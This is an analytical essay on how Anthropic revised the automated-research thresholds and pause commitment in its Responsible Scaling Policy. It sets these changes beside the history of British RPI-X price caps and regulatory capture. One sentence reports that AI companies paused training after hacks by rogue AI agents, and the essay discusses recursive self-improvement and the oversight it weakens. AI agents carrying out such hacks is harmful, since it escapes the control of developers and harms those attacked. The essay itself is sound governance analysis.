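Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this in April with two routes to the threshold. The substitution route requires models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The acceleration route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend could lead to further acceleration.

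In July, version 3.4 added a requirement to the acceleration route that progress be twice as fast as the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It also required further acceleration to be likely, rather than only possible as before.

Let P be the current pace of progress, B the average pace from 2018 to 2024, C the pace expected today without AI's help, and H the fastest extended pace achieved without it. The doubling conditions are then roughly:

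- Version 3.0: P ≥ 2B
- Version 3.1: P ≥ 2C
- Version 3.4: P ≥ 2 × max(C, H)

The table applies them to four invented cases in which the average pace from 2018 to 2024 was 10 units a year.

| Case | P | C | H | v3.0 | v3.1 | v3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a steady pace | 20 | 10 | 10 | Met | Met | Met |
| AI offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress | 10 | 4 | 10 | Not met | Met | Not met |
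| AI speeds up a field that had already accelerated | 24 | 16 | 16 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Researchers become twice as productive, but progress rises only 30 percent | 13 | 10 | 10 | Depends on the reading | Not met | Not met |

This number triggers further duties, so a higher base loosens the commitment. The fixed base in version 3.0 would have made the threshold easier to reach as ordinary progress sped up. The change to a moving base in version 3.1 could make the threshold easier or harder to reach. The July change could only make it harder to reach, because anything that satisfies the doubling condition in version 3.4 also satisfies the one in version 3.1.

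Anthropic explained the July change with the second case in the table, in which AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere. Overall progress would then stay constant, and there would be a strong argument that it would not accelerate. The company wanted to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next, but wrote that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

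Readers could have taken the doubling in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic announced version 3.1 as a clarification that it had meant doubling the progress of AI capabilities, and said the substance had not changed significantly. In the changelog, however, it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to reflect its intent.

The two readings differ greatly. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, which makes ninefold growth overall. Doubling that pace means 81-fold growth a year. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three times their previous pace because 27 is 3 × 3 × 3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that if labor and computing power for experiments matter equally to finding better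 algorithms, and only labor increases, researchers' output must rise by the square of the desired speedup. A threefold speedup in algorithms therefore takes nine times the labor.

Cotra's own range was four to nine times at the start of such an acceleration, and perhaps ten times after several months, because the easiest discoveries are made first. These are rough figures from a simple model, but a company could still pass the productivity reading of version 3.0 long before it approached the threshold in version 3.1.

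### How Anthropic came to meet it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described the company's models as of July 15, a week after the new wording took effect. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR saw a private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, but agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

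A difference of 0.03 means little with this kind of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR later estimated Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

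In a case this close, the choice of base can determine whether the threshold is reached. Anthropic was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, but it also believed that its models had been key to sustaining the faster pace. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic either count part of 2025 as progress without significant help from AI, which could raise H and the threshold with it, or exclude 2025, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

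Anthropic's statements about the threshold then changed within weeks. On November 2, 2026, it wrote in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 9, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner reports that Anthropic stated in an amended filing the next day that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

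These statements are compatible, but they expose a gap in the policy. Since version 3.1, the acceleration route has measured the pace of progress across models, but the automatic requirement for external review and the commitments about rivals still apply when an individual model is "highly capable". If the company has met the threshold but no current model has, it is unclear which of those duties have begun. Anthropic has said it is evaluating the implications.

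Outsiders can't check the determination well, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers speed up, redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redactions included forecasts for future models, according to Zinner, and the November determination rests on such expectations.

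Other companies chose different bases for similar thresholds. Google DeepMind's revised wording, "historical rates", specifies neither the period nor the multiple. In OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, one way to reach the most serious level for AI self-improvement was to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. A speedup is easier to verify against a fixed year than against an estimate of what would have happened without AI, but a fivefold threshold would trigger the duties much later than a doubling.

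### The pause commitment and rival companies

The largest change to Anthropic's policy removed a commitment that contained no number but made the thresholds binding. Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were ready.

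Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The more demanding measures became industry recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. The first was that methods for measuring risk were immature. Models had become good enough to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company had taken precautions anyway, but such uncertain evidence had done little to persuade governments or rivals to act.

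The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. The third reason was that a company would find the strictest requirements very hard to meet alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that concluded that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably require government help.

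Anthropic also described a collective action problem in the policy itself. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken commitments on which many people had based important decisions. But Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. However, that warning did not prepare people for a general withdrawal, because it covered only a specific situation. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that this situation had not yet arisen.

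In place of the general pause, Anthropic adopted commitments that depend on its competitors. They cover three scenarios.

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
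- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay as needed to do so.
- A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

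These commitments do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the case that worries Anthropic most. They also require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so the duty to delay usually does not apply when the evidence is uncertain. Version 3.1 added that the company may pause in other circumstances, and under version 3.4 it would "strongly consider" doing so, but neither version commits it to pausing in those circumstances.

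Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This exception is more precise than Anthropic's general withdrawal because outsiders can often see a rival's release. But OpenAI still judges for itself whether the safeguards are comparable and the added risk acceptable. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said only that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

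Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI each paused training that year after a series of hacks by rogue AI agents. A company can therefore stop for a time without a binding international agreement. But in the same period, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing the most advanced AI development. This suggests that many insiders doubt voluntary pauses are enough.

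Other AI companies loosened their policies too. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), published in July, covers a third-party review that concluded leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Zhu's count of changes to safety frameworks supports the same conclusion.

### Correction or drift

The test for drift covers whether the company could have foreseen the problem, who gained from the change, and whether the commitment still serves its purpose.

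The longer test interval has a reasonable explanation. Nobody had run a testing program like this before 2023, so Anthropic had little basis for knowing how long good tests would take. Anthropic benefited from the change, but anyone who wanted better tests might have too. However, tests every few months protect people only if they give warning before a model becomes dangerous, so a longer interval calls for a larger safety margin. Doubling the interval could pass as a correction on its own, but Anthropic removed the figure for the safety margin in the same revision, and together the changes look like drift from the tests' purpose.

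Anthropic replaced the pause commitment openly and published its reasons, so the commitment did not drift. But the change is weak as a correction on the first question, because Anthropic says it recognized from the start that it would probably be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone, and hoped governments would be coordinating by then. The company also gained a great deal of freedom. If the commitment's purpose was to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptably low whatever others did, Anthropic has abandoned that purpose. If it was to reduce the total risk from all developers, Anthropic's argument may be right, but a narrower exception for careless rivals would have addressed the same concern and kept the commitment in force until such a rival appeared.

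The July 2026 change to the automated-research threshold is the hardest to judge. Anthropic gave a specific reason for it, and a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration should not be met while progress is constant. But the policy also describes the danger as AI that can "dramatically accelerate" the work of large research teams. AI that does most of the research in a slowing field fits that description, and it makes oversight harder even if overall progress does not speed up. The substitution route covers this case only once AI can replace the entire research staff.

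The timing of the July revision also favored Anthropic. The revision made the threshold harder to reach, and it came a week before the date the next Risk Report would cover, when Anthropic's own figures put it very close to a doubling. However, Anthropic had added the words "observe or expect" in April, which allowed it to declare the threshold met in November without waiting for a model that had reached it. The July revision therefore delayed the declaration by about four months at most, though at twice the usual pace, four months brings as much progress as eight months normally would.

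## How RPI-X price caps worked and what happened at each reset

Britain's privatized utilities could not rewrite their own price caps the way an AI company can rewrite a threshold it finds inconvenient. When the government sold the telephone, gas, water and electricity monopolies to investors, ministers set a cap on each company's prices, and independent regulators reset the caps every few years. A company could refuse a new cap, but the regulator could then refer the dispute to an appeal body, the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, whose decision might leave the company worse off.

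### Why Littlechild capped prices instead of profits

In 1982 the government decided to privatize British Telecommunications (BT), which had almost no competitors. The Department of Industry wanted to set maximum and minimum rates of return for BT and reassess them every five years. Alan Walters, the prime minister's economic adviser, thought profit regulation had worked badly in the United States and instead proposed a levy on profits, linked to output. The department asked Stephen Littlechild, an economist who later became the electricity regulator, to compare the two schemes.

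Littlechild, in *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, writes that he disliked both Walters's levy and profit regulation, and his draft report of December 1982 recommended neither. The levy was largely unknown, while the well-known profit regulation gave a firm little reason to become efficient, because a regulator who holds profit to a fixed return must lower prices whenever costs fall and raise them whenever costs rise. With about a week left, Littlechild borrowed an idea from BT's financial advisers. For a planned bond, they had suggested linking BT's price rises to inflation, and the government had asked BT to keep those rises at least two percentage points below inflation. He turned this into a cap on the prices of a basket of services in which BT would not soon face competition. It was also harder for BT to object to an idea that came from its own advisers.

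Littlechild meant the cap to be temporary. He and his colleague Michael Beesley wrote in 1983 that it "holds the fort" until competition arrives. The government later used it for water pipes and electricity wires, where competition was never likely.

### The formula and a five-year example

The cap for each year follows from the cap for the year before:

P(t) = P(t−1) × (1 + RPI − X)

P(t) is the highest average price the firm may charge for the basket in year t. This cap changes each year by RPI minus X, where RPI is the annual percentage rise in the retail price index and X is a fixed percentage.

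If inflation is 5 percent and X is 3, the firm is allowed to raise its price by 2 percent a year. Suppose its price starts at £100, which exactly covers its costs, including a normal return for investors. It then cuts its costs by 1 percent a year, even though other prices are rising.

| Year | Retail prices (start = 100) | Capped price | Cost | Gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | £100.00 | £100.00 | £0 |
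| 1 | 105.0 | £102.00 | £99.00 | £3.00 |
| 2 | 110.3 | £104.04 | £98.01 | £6.03 |
| 3 | 115.8 | £106.12 | £97.03 | £9.09 |
| 4 | 121.6 | £108.24 | £96.06 | £12.18 |
| 5 | 127.6 | £110.41 | £95.10 | £15.31 |

The price falls by more than 13 percent after inflation. The firm earns almost £46 more than a normal return on a customer who buys one unit a year. It keeps that money because the cap depends only on inflation and X, so cutting costs doesn't lower the price before the reset. At the reset, the regulator can see that the service costs £95.10 and can cut the price by about 14 percent at once or lower it gradually. Customers receive the savings late, but the firm would have had much less reason to find them if its profits had been regulated yearly.

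The incentive to cut costs weakens as the reset approaches. A permanent saving of £1 per unit made in the first year is worth £5 to the firm by the end of the fifth, while the same saving made in the fifth year is worth £1. If the cap is meant to keep prices close to costs, it also becomes effectively looser. In the example, the capped price rises from 100 to 116 percent of cost with no change to X.

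### Bargaining over the first X

Littlechild expected the government and BT to agree on X in a few weeks, since ministers only had to choose between lower prices for customers (a high X) and a higher sale price for the Treasury (a low X). Agreement instead took about 15 months. The Treasury wanted X between 3 and 5 percent, perhaps even 7.5, while BT wanted zero or at most 1.

They settled on an X of 3 by widening the basket to include long-distance calls. BT had long used profits from those calls to subsidize local ones, and competition was about to end the subsidy by forcing long-distance prices down. If the cap had covered only local calls, X would have been much smaller or negative. The Treasury got the number it wanted, but the wider basket made that number easier for BT to meet.

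Ministers set the later caps with less public argument and little more explanation. British Gas received RPI − 2 in 1986, without any competition or restructuring. For the British Airports Authority in 1987, officials forecast revenues and costs, tried different values of X in a financial model, and reported that "a value of 1 was chosen". The Monopolies and Mergers Commission then had to advise on Manchester Airport. Littlechild, who sat on the panel, saw merit in choosing 1 again simply because the other airports had it. The Commission accepted Manchester's own assumptions, some of which it thought cautious, and recommended RPI − 1.

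Water companies needed large investments to meet new quality standards, so in 1989 they received caps of RPI + K for ten years. K ranged from 3 to 7 percent in the first five years and from 0 to 5.5 percent in the next five. Littlechild had recommended a single X for all ten water authorities, partly to avoid ten separate negotiations, but he now thinks he underestimated how much their circumstances differed. In *Incentive regulation from the inside*, a lecture on the same events, Littlechild (2024) adds that the caps became gradually more lenient as the government tried to make each sale a success.

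When regulators came to reset the caps, they tightened them.

| Company | First cap | First reset |
|---|---|---|
| BT | RPI − 3 | RPI − 4.5, on a somewhat wider basket |
| British Gas | RPI − 2 | RPI − 5, later eased to RPI − 4 |
| National Grid (long-distance electricity lines) | RPI − 0 | RPI − 3 |

The regulators had no common method for choosing X. The telephone regulator chose X so that BT's forecast return would fall to its cost of capital (the return investors require) by the end of the next price-cap period. The gas regulator told Littlechild that he wanted an X that British Gas would agonize over accepting.

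### The 1993–95 electricity review

Twelve regional electricity companies owned the local wires in England and Wales. The government believed they had to refurbish their networks, and it wanted profitable companies that investors would buy. It therefore let their distribution charges rise each year until March 1995 by inflation plus between 0 and 2.5 percentage points, with an average of 1.3. The Treasury had refused to assume inflation above 6 percent when it set the caps, but inflation turned out to be 10.9 percent. Littlechild reports that, as a result, prices and revenues ran about 5 percent above what the government had promised.

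Profits soon exceeded the forecasts in the sale prospectus, and in March 1992 a parliamentary committee demanded an early review. Littlechild, by then the regulator, refused. BT had once voluntarily frozen its prices when the formula allowed a rise, but he doubted that twelve companies with different caps would all do the same. If one refused, he would have to back down or override terms that investors had accepted barely two years earlier. He also argued that early intervention would raise the cost of capital and encourage companies to ask for higher prices whenever their costs rose. The economist Dieter Helm replied that the companies would hardly have stopped cutting costs if Littlechild had lowered prices, and that his restraint had let them cut costs more slowly.

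The scheduled review began in October 1993. Because profits were already high, Littlechild planned an immediate price cut followed by a yearly X. The table shows how much the proposals changed. The equivalent yearly cut is the X that would give a company the same present value of revenue without an immediate cut. The last figure is calculated from the average cuts, using a discount rate of 7 percent.

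| Stage | Immediate cut | X afterwards | Equivalent yearly cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' plans, early 1994 | None | 0 on average | 0 percent |
| First letter, April 1994 | 24 to 40 percent | 3 | 13 percent |
| Second letter, June 1994 | Less than in April | 2 | Just under 8 percent |
| Published proposals, August 1994 | 11, 14 or 17 percent | 2 | 6.6 percent |
| Final caps, July 1995 | As in August, plus 10 to 13 percent in the second year | 2 in the second year, then 3 | About 10 percent |

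The April letter was a negotiating tactic. Littlechild had asked his staff for the lowest conceivable value of every cost, knowing that he couldn't defend them all, so that the companies would have to argue for higher ones. The letter was confidential, but at least one company leaked it and share prices fell. He reprimanded the companies and the leaks stopped, so investors never learned how far he had since moved from the position in the letter.

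The August caps were tougher than those of any other regulated company, and Littlechild estimated that they were worth more than £2.5 billion to customers over five years. But share prices surged because investors had expected worse, and newspapers concluded that the companies had won. Even the chairs of the electricity consumer committees, who were normally supportive, complained that "X is only 2". They were judging the cap by its most familiar number, but most of the reduction came from the immediate cut.

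In December 1994 Trafalgar House, a conglomerate, made a takeover bid for Northern Electric, one of the companies facing the largest price cut. Northern defended itself in February 1995 by promising its shareholders a package worth £560 million. The Daily Telegraph pointed out that less than five years earlier the government had sold the whole company for £300 million, and called on Littlechild to resign.

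The package was weaker evidence of slack in the price caps than it looked. Roughly half of it came from Northern's stake in National Grid, and all the companies' shares had risen because investors hoped for more takeovers. More convincingly, the regulator's staff calculated that if the August proposals were about right, the first caps should have averaged RPI − 1.5, instead of RPI + 1.3, to bring prices to the same level. By that measure, the government had set the first caps almost three percentage points a year too high for five years.

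It is less clear that the August proposals were also too soft. Littlechild's staff calculated that they could have argued for immediate cuts of 34 to 38 percent by choosing the toughest assumption on every item. Beesley, their adviser, replied that this would have been a different judgment but no better informed. Littlechild believed that critics were really asking him to take back past profits, which would have broken the promise that made companies cut costs.

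### How the regulator reopened the caps

By March 1995 all twelve companies had accepted the new caps, which were due to start on April 1. Littlechild could find no significant error in them, but he decided they would not survive public anger and that reopening them later would do more damage than doing so immediately. Michael Heseltine, the responsible minister, had told him he would support a reopening and would have to consider acting himself if Littlechild did nothing.

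Littlechild still needed a reason. The law required him to consider any representations on the new licenses, but nobody had objected so far. He asked a representative of a large energy users' group whether it had thought of making a submission, which could argue that Northern's defense and the rise in share prices were new information. The group made a submission, which Littlechild describes as a "fig leaf."

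The regulator announced on March 7 that he would reopen the price caps. The regional companies' shares fell by 20 percent. Shares in the two main electricity generators fell by 10 percent, although his decision did not cover them. The government had finished selling £4 billion of the generators' shares the day before. The agreed cuts for the first year went ahead while he reconsidered the rest.

Littlechild's staff found no reason to change their forecasts of operating costs or investment, or the allowed return of 7 percent. Geoff Horton, who led the work, started instead from a total that the public might accept, between £1.2 billion and £1.5 billion, and looked for changes in the assumptions that could justify it. He found two in June, when the Monopolies and Mergers Commission ruled on a separate appeal by Scottish Hydro-Electric. The Commission would not let the company charge customers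 for redundancy programs, because it thought they should pay for themselves. It also rejected the way Littlechild had adjusted the value of the company's assets. This loosened Scottish Hydro-Electric's cap, but applying the same principle to the regional companies made their caps much tighter.

All twelve companies accepted the revised caps. Based on the average figures, distribution prices would fall by about 32 percent in real terms by the last year of the control, compared with 21 percent under the August proposals.

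Customers gained from the reopening, and the slack in the first caps gave them a fair claim to some gain. But Littlechild's official reason was a pretext he had helped to create, and he chose the change in asset value largely because it was defensible and large enough. He now thinks he should probably have acted earlier, perhaps by agreeing on a one-off price cut after 1992. That would have been easier to defend, because part of the early profit came from the Treasury's inflation forecast, and returning that part to customers would not have penalized anyone for cutting costs.

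### How X became the result of other parameters

The same review produced the method that British regulators have used, with variations, ever since. They begin with the revenue a company needs each year:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (asset base × allowed return)

The asset base is the value of what investors have put into the company and not yet recovered. The regulator forecasts each part for every year of the coming period, assuming an efficient company. It then finds a starting price and an X that make the present value of revenue equal the present value of costs. Ministers had bargained over X directly, but under this method the regulator calculates it last.

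The asset base was the most powerful parameter in 1995. Littlechild did not want to rely on the companies' own accounts, so he started from what investors had paid when the government sold the shares. Those values were about 60 percent of the values in the companies' current-cost accounts. The cost of capital had fallen by a third since the sale, so in 1994 he raised the values by 50 percent. This kept the income the same, because two thirds of the old return was now earned on one and a half times the old value. The Commission questioned why customers should keep paying for the old income if finance had become cheaper. In July 1995 Littlechild reduced the increase to 15 percent, which was worth about £1 billion to customers.

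Suppose investors bought a hypothetical company for £1,000 million, and it has operating costs of £150 million a year, annual depreciation of £50 million and an allowed return of 7 percent. With a 50 percent uplift on the purchase price, its allowed revenue is £305 million a year. With a 15 percent uplift, it is £280.5 million, or 8 percent less, even though the estimate of how efficient the company can be has not changed.

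X is also hard to interpret without the starting price. An immediate cut of 14 percent followed by X = 2 brings in about as much revenue over five years as X = 6.5 with no immediate cut. The first path gives customers a larger reduction at once, although its lower X makes it look softer. It ends with a real price of 79 percent of the original, while the second ends at 71 percent and is more likely to leave the company making losses by the last year.

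The number of parameters has kept growing. Oxera's *2014*, a review of British regulation by an economics consultancy, describes how the water and energy regulators began to set one allowance for total spending, with a fixed percentage of it added to the asset base and the rest recovered from customers immediately. These allowances still depend heavily on forecasts, which companies have an interest in making high. In its latest decision on energy networks, the energy regulator Ofgem allowed 85 percent of the baseline spending that companies had asked for, up from 74 percent in its draft, according to Oxera's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations*. Ofgem also assumed that the companies would become 1 percent more efficient each year.

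### From five years to eight and back

Most early caps lasted three to five years. Water's ten-year caps were the exception, and the regulator soon replaced them with five-year ones. In 2008 Ofgem opened a broad review called RPI-X@20. Oxera's *RPI* (2008) gives two of the main reasons: the system was due for a review after two decades, and the networks would have to change to carry much more renewable energy.

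The result, in October 2010, was RIIO, a framework in which revenue depends on incentives, innovation and outputs. Companies earn rewards or pay penalties according to how well they deliver outputs such as reliability, safety and customer satisfaction. Ofgem's *Regulating energy networks for the future* credited RPI-X with lower prices, better service and more than £35 billion of investment, but expected networks to need another £32 billion by 2020, almost double the earlier rate. RIIO kept the upfront cap, the link to inflation and the return on an asset base.

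Ofgem also extended each price cap from five years to eight, because it wanted companies to plan further ahead and expected to save effort by holding fewer full reviews. Halfway through, it would consider only whether companies needed to deliver different outputs, and would change the allowed return and other parameters only if those outputs required it. Several companies feared that this midpoint check would grow into a full review, so that the cap would in effect last only four years.

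A longer period between resets magnifies the regulator's errors. If the earlier example runs for eight years instead of five, the firm's total gain rises from £46 to £111 per unit, more than double for a period only 60 percent longer. The prospect of a larger gain gives the firm a strong incentive to make an effort, but the gain is an expensive mistake if it comes from a forecast that was too generous.

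In its *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018), Ofgem acknowledged that it had set some cost allowances too high and some performance targets too low, that returns had been higher than expected, and that the eight-year price control had limited its ability to correct these errors. It returned to a default length of five years. It considered keeping eight years with a wider midpoint review, but concluded that this would only create two short price controls. Almost all respondents supported the change to five years, and only one network company opposed it.

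Five years has remained the standard length for a price control. The current controls on electricity transmission and on gas networks run from April 2026 to March 2031 (Ofgem, *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document*, 2025). The next control on local electricity networks will run from April 2028 to March 2033 (Oxera, *Ofgem's RIIO-ED3 SSMD*, 2026).

### What the caps achieved

By Littlechild's figures, the price controls that began in 1995 and 2000 together cut electricity distribution prices by more than half in real terms, and transmission prices fell by about 40 percent over a slightly shorter period. Distribution companies' operating costs fell from about £2.83 billion in 1994/95 to £2.27 billion three years later. Ofgem's chief executive said in a 2008 speech, quoted by Oxera, that the number of power cuts had also fallen by 11 percent and their duration by 30 percent over the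 fifteen years to 2005.

The caps were only one cause of the savings and price cuts. Decades of state ownership had left plenty of waste to remove, and managers who now held shares had their own reasons to remove it. Some of the later price cuts also reversed a rise under the first caps, which had let distribution prices increase by almost 7 percent in real terms. In the following decade, once the easy savings had gone, the caps brought no significant price reduction on average. Still, a former analyst told Littlechild that the companies had surprised themselves with how much they could save, which suggests that no regulator could have ordered the same cuts in 1990.

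When the system failed, it was mostly because forecasts were wrong. Helm (2015), in *Regulatory credibility and the irresistible urge to meddle*, argues that high utility profits in the 1990s and 2000s came mainly from falling interest rates, which regulators repeatedly failed to predict. Companies kept the difference between the allowed and the actual cost of borrowing, though they had done little to earn it. In 1997 a new Labour government taxed the privatized utilities' windfall profits.

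The caps also lost the simplicity that had been a reason to adopt them. Littlechild allowed ten months for his proposals in 1993 and 1994, but he cites an estimate that the process for the second round of RIIO took at least five years. One rail decision ran to 958 pages. Ofgem's chief executive complained in 2008 that some of its schemes were "virtually unfathomable" to outsiders, and Oxera found in 2014 that the reforms had not noticeably reduced the complexity.

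### What a fixed period protects and what it attracts

Fixing X for a set period lets a company keep its gains from cutting costs until the reset, and protects investors from a regulator who might take those gains as soon as they appear. It also protects customers, because a company whose costs rise faster than expected cannot simply pass them on. These protections depend on people believing that X will not change before the reset.

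But the same period makes profits visible for years before customers share in them. Few voters can tell whether a company earned its profit by working better or because the Treasury's inflation forecast was wrong, and politicians gain little by explaining the difference. Helm finds it hard to think of many periods without some intervention. One water regulator pushed through "voluntary" profit sharing, and another pressed companies to give up price increases to which they were entitled. Expected losses can also create pressure to intervene, because companies may respond by cutting investment.

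Helm and Littlechild draw different lessons. Helm would keep long fixed periods but remove the windfalls that provoke intervention, as Ofgem did in RIIO by tying the allowed cost of debt to market interest rates. Ofgem later dropped the eight-year period he had praised, but in 2018 it said that indexing the cost of debt had benefited consumers significantly. Littlechild has come to doubt that regulators can stay out for long fixed periods. He would have companies and customers negotiate the terms, watch the results and adjust the terms in response, although he concedes that they would have to consider the effect on incentives.

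That effect can appear even when nobody changes the cap. Helm writes that companies soon learned how far they could outperform their caps before the risk of intervention became high. A company near that limit has little to gain from further savings, no matter how many years remain on its cap.

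## How regulated firms influence the parameters of a cap

Regulated companies can influence the next cap indirectly by limiting their savings to avoid intervention, as Helm describes. More directly, they supply most of the forecasts behind a cap and can appeal if they dislike it. Economists call the result regulatory capture when the rules come to serve the firm. Most of the influence on British and American price caps came from companies knowing more than their regulators, rather than from the corruption the term suggests.

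### Bribery and superior information

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now identify his article with "regulatory capture", but it never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Even an appreciative essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

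Stigler said little about how influence works inside an agency. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's 1991 theory of capture addresses this with a three-tier model of a legislature, an agency and a firm. The legislature can't observe the firm's costs, but the agency sometimes can. If the agency learns that costs are low, the firm gains when the agency claims to have learned nothing. The firm therefore has a reason to reward the agency for its silence, perhaps with money or a well-paid job later.

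Even an honest agency can set a generous number, because the firm holds the data and chooses what to show. Laws against bribery don't help when the regulator can't check a firm's cost forecast. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) covers this kind of informational lobbying, as well as coercive pressure and "revolving doors", through which officials move into jobs in the industry.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture more strictly, as regulation that an industry consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest by its own intent and action. According to Wallach, they note that most people who allege capture make no rigorous causal case for it. They also conclude that capture is a matter of degree.

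### The ratchet effect

A firm can influence its next target through its results as well as its arguments. If good results lead to a stricter target, the firm has an incentive to hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect.

Suppose a firm's cost is £100 per unit. With extra effort it can reduce this to £90, but each period of effort costs it £6, which the regulator can't see. The first cap is £100. The table compares a regulator who sets the second cap at the cost observed in the first period with one who keeps the cap at £100.

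| Rule for the second cap | Firm's effort | Gain in period 1 | Second cap | Gain in period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to observed cost | Both periods | £4 | £90 | −£6 | −£2 |
| Equal to observed cost | Second period only | £0 | £100 | £4 | £4 |
| Stays at £100 | Both periods | £4 | £100 | £4 | £8 |

Under the first rule the regulator tries to take the whole saving, so the firm does best by waiting and the regulator gets none of it. Customers pay £200 over the two periods, when they would have paid £190 if the firm had made the effort from the start.

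More generally, let s be the saving, e the cost of the effort, and d the amount by which the regulator lowers the second cap after seeing the saving. The firm earns 2(s − e) − d if it makes the effort in both periods and s − e if it waits, so it holds back whenever d is greater than s − e. In the example, it would accept a cut of up to £4.

One-off savings are less vulnerable. If the firm can close a surplus depot and save £10 in every later period, it gains £10 in total whether it acts in the first period or the second, so it has no reason to wait. This may help explain why Britain's newly privatized utilities cut costs so quickly. Stanley's *Price Controls*, a guide by a commentator on British regulation, describes a cycle in which companies insist a target is impossible, beat it, then receive a tighter one.

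### Cost forecasts

The best-documented British case is the first round of RIIO, Ofgem's eight-year price controls on electricity networks, which ran to 2021 for transmission and 2023 for distribution. *Electricity networks* (2020), by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found that companies expected average returns of 9.2 percent a year after inflation. Ofgem had designed the controls to allow roughly 2.5 to 10.5 percent, and had expected only the best performers to get near the top.

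Ofgem based each company's spending allowance on its assessment of the company's forecasts, and let the company keep about half of anything it didn't spend. If Ofgem accepted a forecast that was £100 million too high, shareholders could gain about £50 million without the company becoming any more efficient. By 2019 transmission companies expected to spend 16 percent less than their allowances and distribution companies 3 percent less. Rewards for underspending came to about £1.4 billion.

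Companies earned some of that money by becoming more efficient than anyone could have foreseen, according to Ofgem. But Ofgem also believed they had probably overstated their costs in some areas, and inflation and demand for new connections were lower than expected. The National Audit Office did not estimate how much of the £1.4 billion came from each cause. It suggested that Ofgem investigate the overstatement before setting the next allowances.

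The next round shows how far a number can move during a review. National Grid's electricity transmission business asked for a baseline allowance of £7.1 billion. Ofgem offered £3.3 billion in its draft and £5.3 billion in its final decision five months later, according to Oxera's *RIIO-2 Final Determinations*. Over the same months, Ofgem reduced the industry's penalties for poorly justified costs from £263 million to £60 million. The transmission companies had submitted more evidence, and Ofgem had corrected errors in its models. But a company that had padded its plan would also have responded to the draft with more evidence, so the £2 billion increase does not show whether National Grid had padded its plan.

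### The allowed return

Regulators cannot observe the return that investors require, so they estimate it:

required return = safe rate + (market return − safe rate) × beta

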